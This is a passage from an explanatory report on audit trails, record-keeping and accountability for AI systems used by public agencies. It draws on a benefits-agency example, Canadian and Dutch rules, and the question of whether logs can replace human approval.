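The benefits agency can explain what it applied only if it recorded this at the time. From the record above, it could tell the claimant that its software treated the 2,400 euros on her March payslip as regular wages, and that her payment would have continued if the software had recognised 550 euros of it as a bonus. A description of the current model might be wrong, because the agency may have replaced the version that read her payslip. However, the right to an explanation depends on an automated decision under Article 22. If a caseworker properly reviewed the case, the claimant may have to rely on national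 rules about giving reasons instead.

Canada's rules also cover systems that only assist officials. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, as it stood before the June 2025 amendments, the senior official in charge of a programme must document the system's decisions and ensure that the data it uses and generates are traceable. If the department uses a vendor's proprietary software, it must receive and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it. Under these terms, the benefits agency could test reader 3.2 on a disputed payslip even after the vendor had moved on to version 4.

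### What to keep

An audit trail can become a privacy risk. The benefits agency's AI system reads 10,000 documents a day, and 9,700 of them do not lead to a "no longer eligible" message. Copying every document into the trail would create a second archive of data on wages, union dues and church tax. The Government of Canada advises departments to log the type of data an agent passes to a tool, but to log the raw values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires it.

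An investigator needs the exact values for the 300 documents that could cause someone to lose a payment. For the others, the identifier, model version and result will usually be enough. The payslip can stay in the claimant's file as long as the agency preserves the original version and stores its fingerprint in the trail. If the agency later has to delete the payslip, the chain of fingerprints remains intact.

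Someone could still recover a short entry, such as a wage, from its fingerprint by trying every plausible wage until one matched. Developers can prevent this by combining the wage with a long random number before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting that number when they delete the wage.

The trail also contains data about staff. A manager could use the 41 seconds in the record to investigate a wrongful suspension or to press slower caseworkers to work faster. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, but this requirement does not settle how managers may use the records. The agency could limit access to investigations and quality checks, and log who opens the trail.

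Storing audit records is usually a smaller problem than the time people spend reading them. If a public body keeps copies of 10,000 documents a day at half a megabyte each, they take up 5 gigabytes a day, or 1.25 terabytes in a year of 250 working days. An AI agent that takes 40 steps per case and logs the same half megabyte of background material at each step would write 200 gigabytes for 10,000 cases. Storing the background once per case would reduce this to about 5 gigabytes.

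### Who answers for which error

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models. They distinguish between providers (who supply the model), integrators (who connect it to data and tools), deployers (who put it to use) and overseers. In their view, organisations routinely deploy such models without a named person who answers for them, a traceable record or a clear way to correct errors. They present this as the reason for their review, not as a measured failure rate.

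In the benefits agency, the employer who supplied the payslip and the housing office that stopped the subsidy are also part of the chain. The record can help to divide responsibility between them:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The payslip listed the bonus as a wage | The employer | The original payslip |
| The model misread a clear payslip | The agency, which can hold the vendor to its contract | Input, output and model version |
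| The vendor replaced the model without notice | The vendor, and the agency if it ran no checks | The change in version |
| The rule left out a legally required warning | The owner of the rule | Rule version and its approval |
| The caseworker ignored a letter about the bonus | The caseworker, if she had time to read it | Screen and time spent |
| The rent subsidy did not resume | The housing office, if it received the correction | The reversal message |

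The agency should nevertheless answer to the claimant first, whoever made the mistake, because it stopped her payment. Otherwise she would have to prove whether the employer, the vendor or the caseworker was at fault, using records that other people hold. The agency can seek compensation from the vendor afterwards.

### Owners and changes

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that proving human oversight takes more than an organisation chart. The evidence should identify the reviewer, what they may decide, when they must intervene and to whom they pass a problem. It should also include a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

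The Government of Canada wants each AI agent to have a named owner, who remains accountable even when the agent acts alone within its permissions. A delegate should cover the owner's absences. When the owner leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes over. HMRC's Child Benefit programme, by contrast, had no single senior official responsible for it.

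Owners also need to know about changes to their triggers. The benefits agency could keep a list of each trigger's event, action, owner, legal basis and approved version. Nobody could change a rule without the owner's approval, and the audit trail would record every change. The broker, the software that passes on messages, could deliver AI results only to subscribers on the list. The payments department then could not start using a reader built for statistics without its team finding out.

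The Government of Canada recommends reassessing an agent when its tools, data, permissions or scope change, or when the relevant law or policy changes. If an agency's list of triggers records the legal basis for each one, the agency can find every trigger that depends on an amended section of the law. An audit trail alone would not reveal that an action is unlawful. In the Australian job-seeker scheme, a perfect trail would have shown the software following its rules exactly, but the agencies' quality checks wrongly assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

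### What public registers leave out

Dutch public bodies have entered 1,000 algorithms in the government's register since early 2023, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025). The data protection authority wants registration to be mandatory for these bodies. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, public authorities may not use such a system if they find that it is missing from the EU's database.

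A register entry can reassure people without giving them much to check. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examines a Dutch municipality's entry for Avola, the rule-based benefits tool whose stated safeguard is that caseworkers have the final say. Eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and an ombudsman's office took part in the study. One pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or have to justify any disagreement with the tool to quality assurance staff.

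According to the entry, the municipality had assessed the tool's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the entry did not include the findings. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and found no evidence of violations. However, the answer to the form's question about how the municipality measured errors was that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The municipality could hardly know that errors were marginal without counting them.

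Avola also sends incident reports to its vendor, but participants could not tell whether these dealt with individual cases or only technical faults. If staff only look at complaints one by one, a recurring error may never reach the developers. The study covered eight participants and one register entry, so it cannot show how well registers work in general, but it does suggest that publishing figures from the audit trail alongside the description would improve them. The benefits agency could report how many payments it suspended, how many suspensions it later reversed and how long claimants waited for their money.

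### Whether a record can replace approval

An agency with a complete audit trail can find and correct errors later, so it might want to drop its approval gates. A trail has one clear advantage over a caseworker who reviews payslips one at a time, because a single search can find every household affected by the same mistake.

But a record prevents harm only if someone reads it in time. The suspension in the table took effect on 2 April, four weeks before the payment was due. If staff had checked it within a week, they could have lifted it before the household lost any money. If auditors look at the trail only every 60 working days, then at 15 errors a day, 900 households will go through a wrongful suspension between audits. When software sends an armed patrol, staff may have only minutes to catch a mistake.

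Reading every entry in the audit trail would take as long as approving every suspension, while checking only a sample would leave most individual errors uncorrected. The prospect of an audit may make officials more careful, but it has no such effect on a document reader.

An audit trail can replace human approval where each error does little harm, or where staff will reliably find and reverse errors before they do harm. For each type of action the AI triggers, the agency should specify who reads the records and how soon after the action, then test whether that leaves enough time to undo a mistake.
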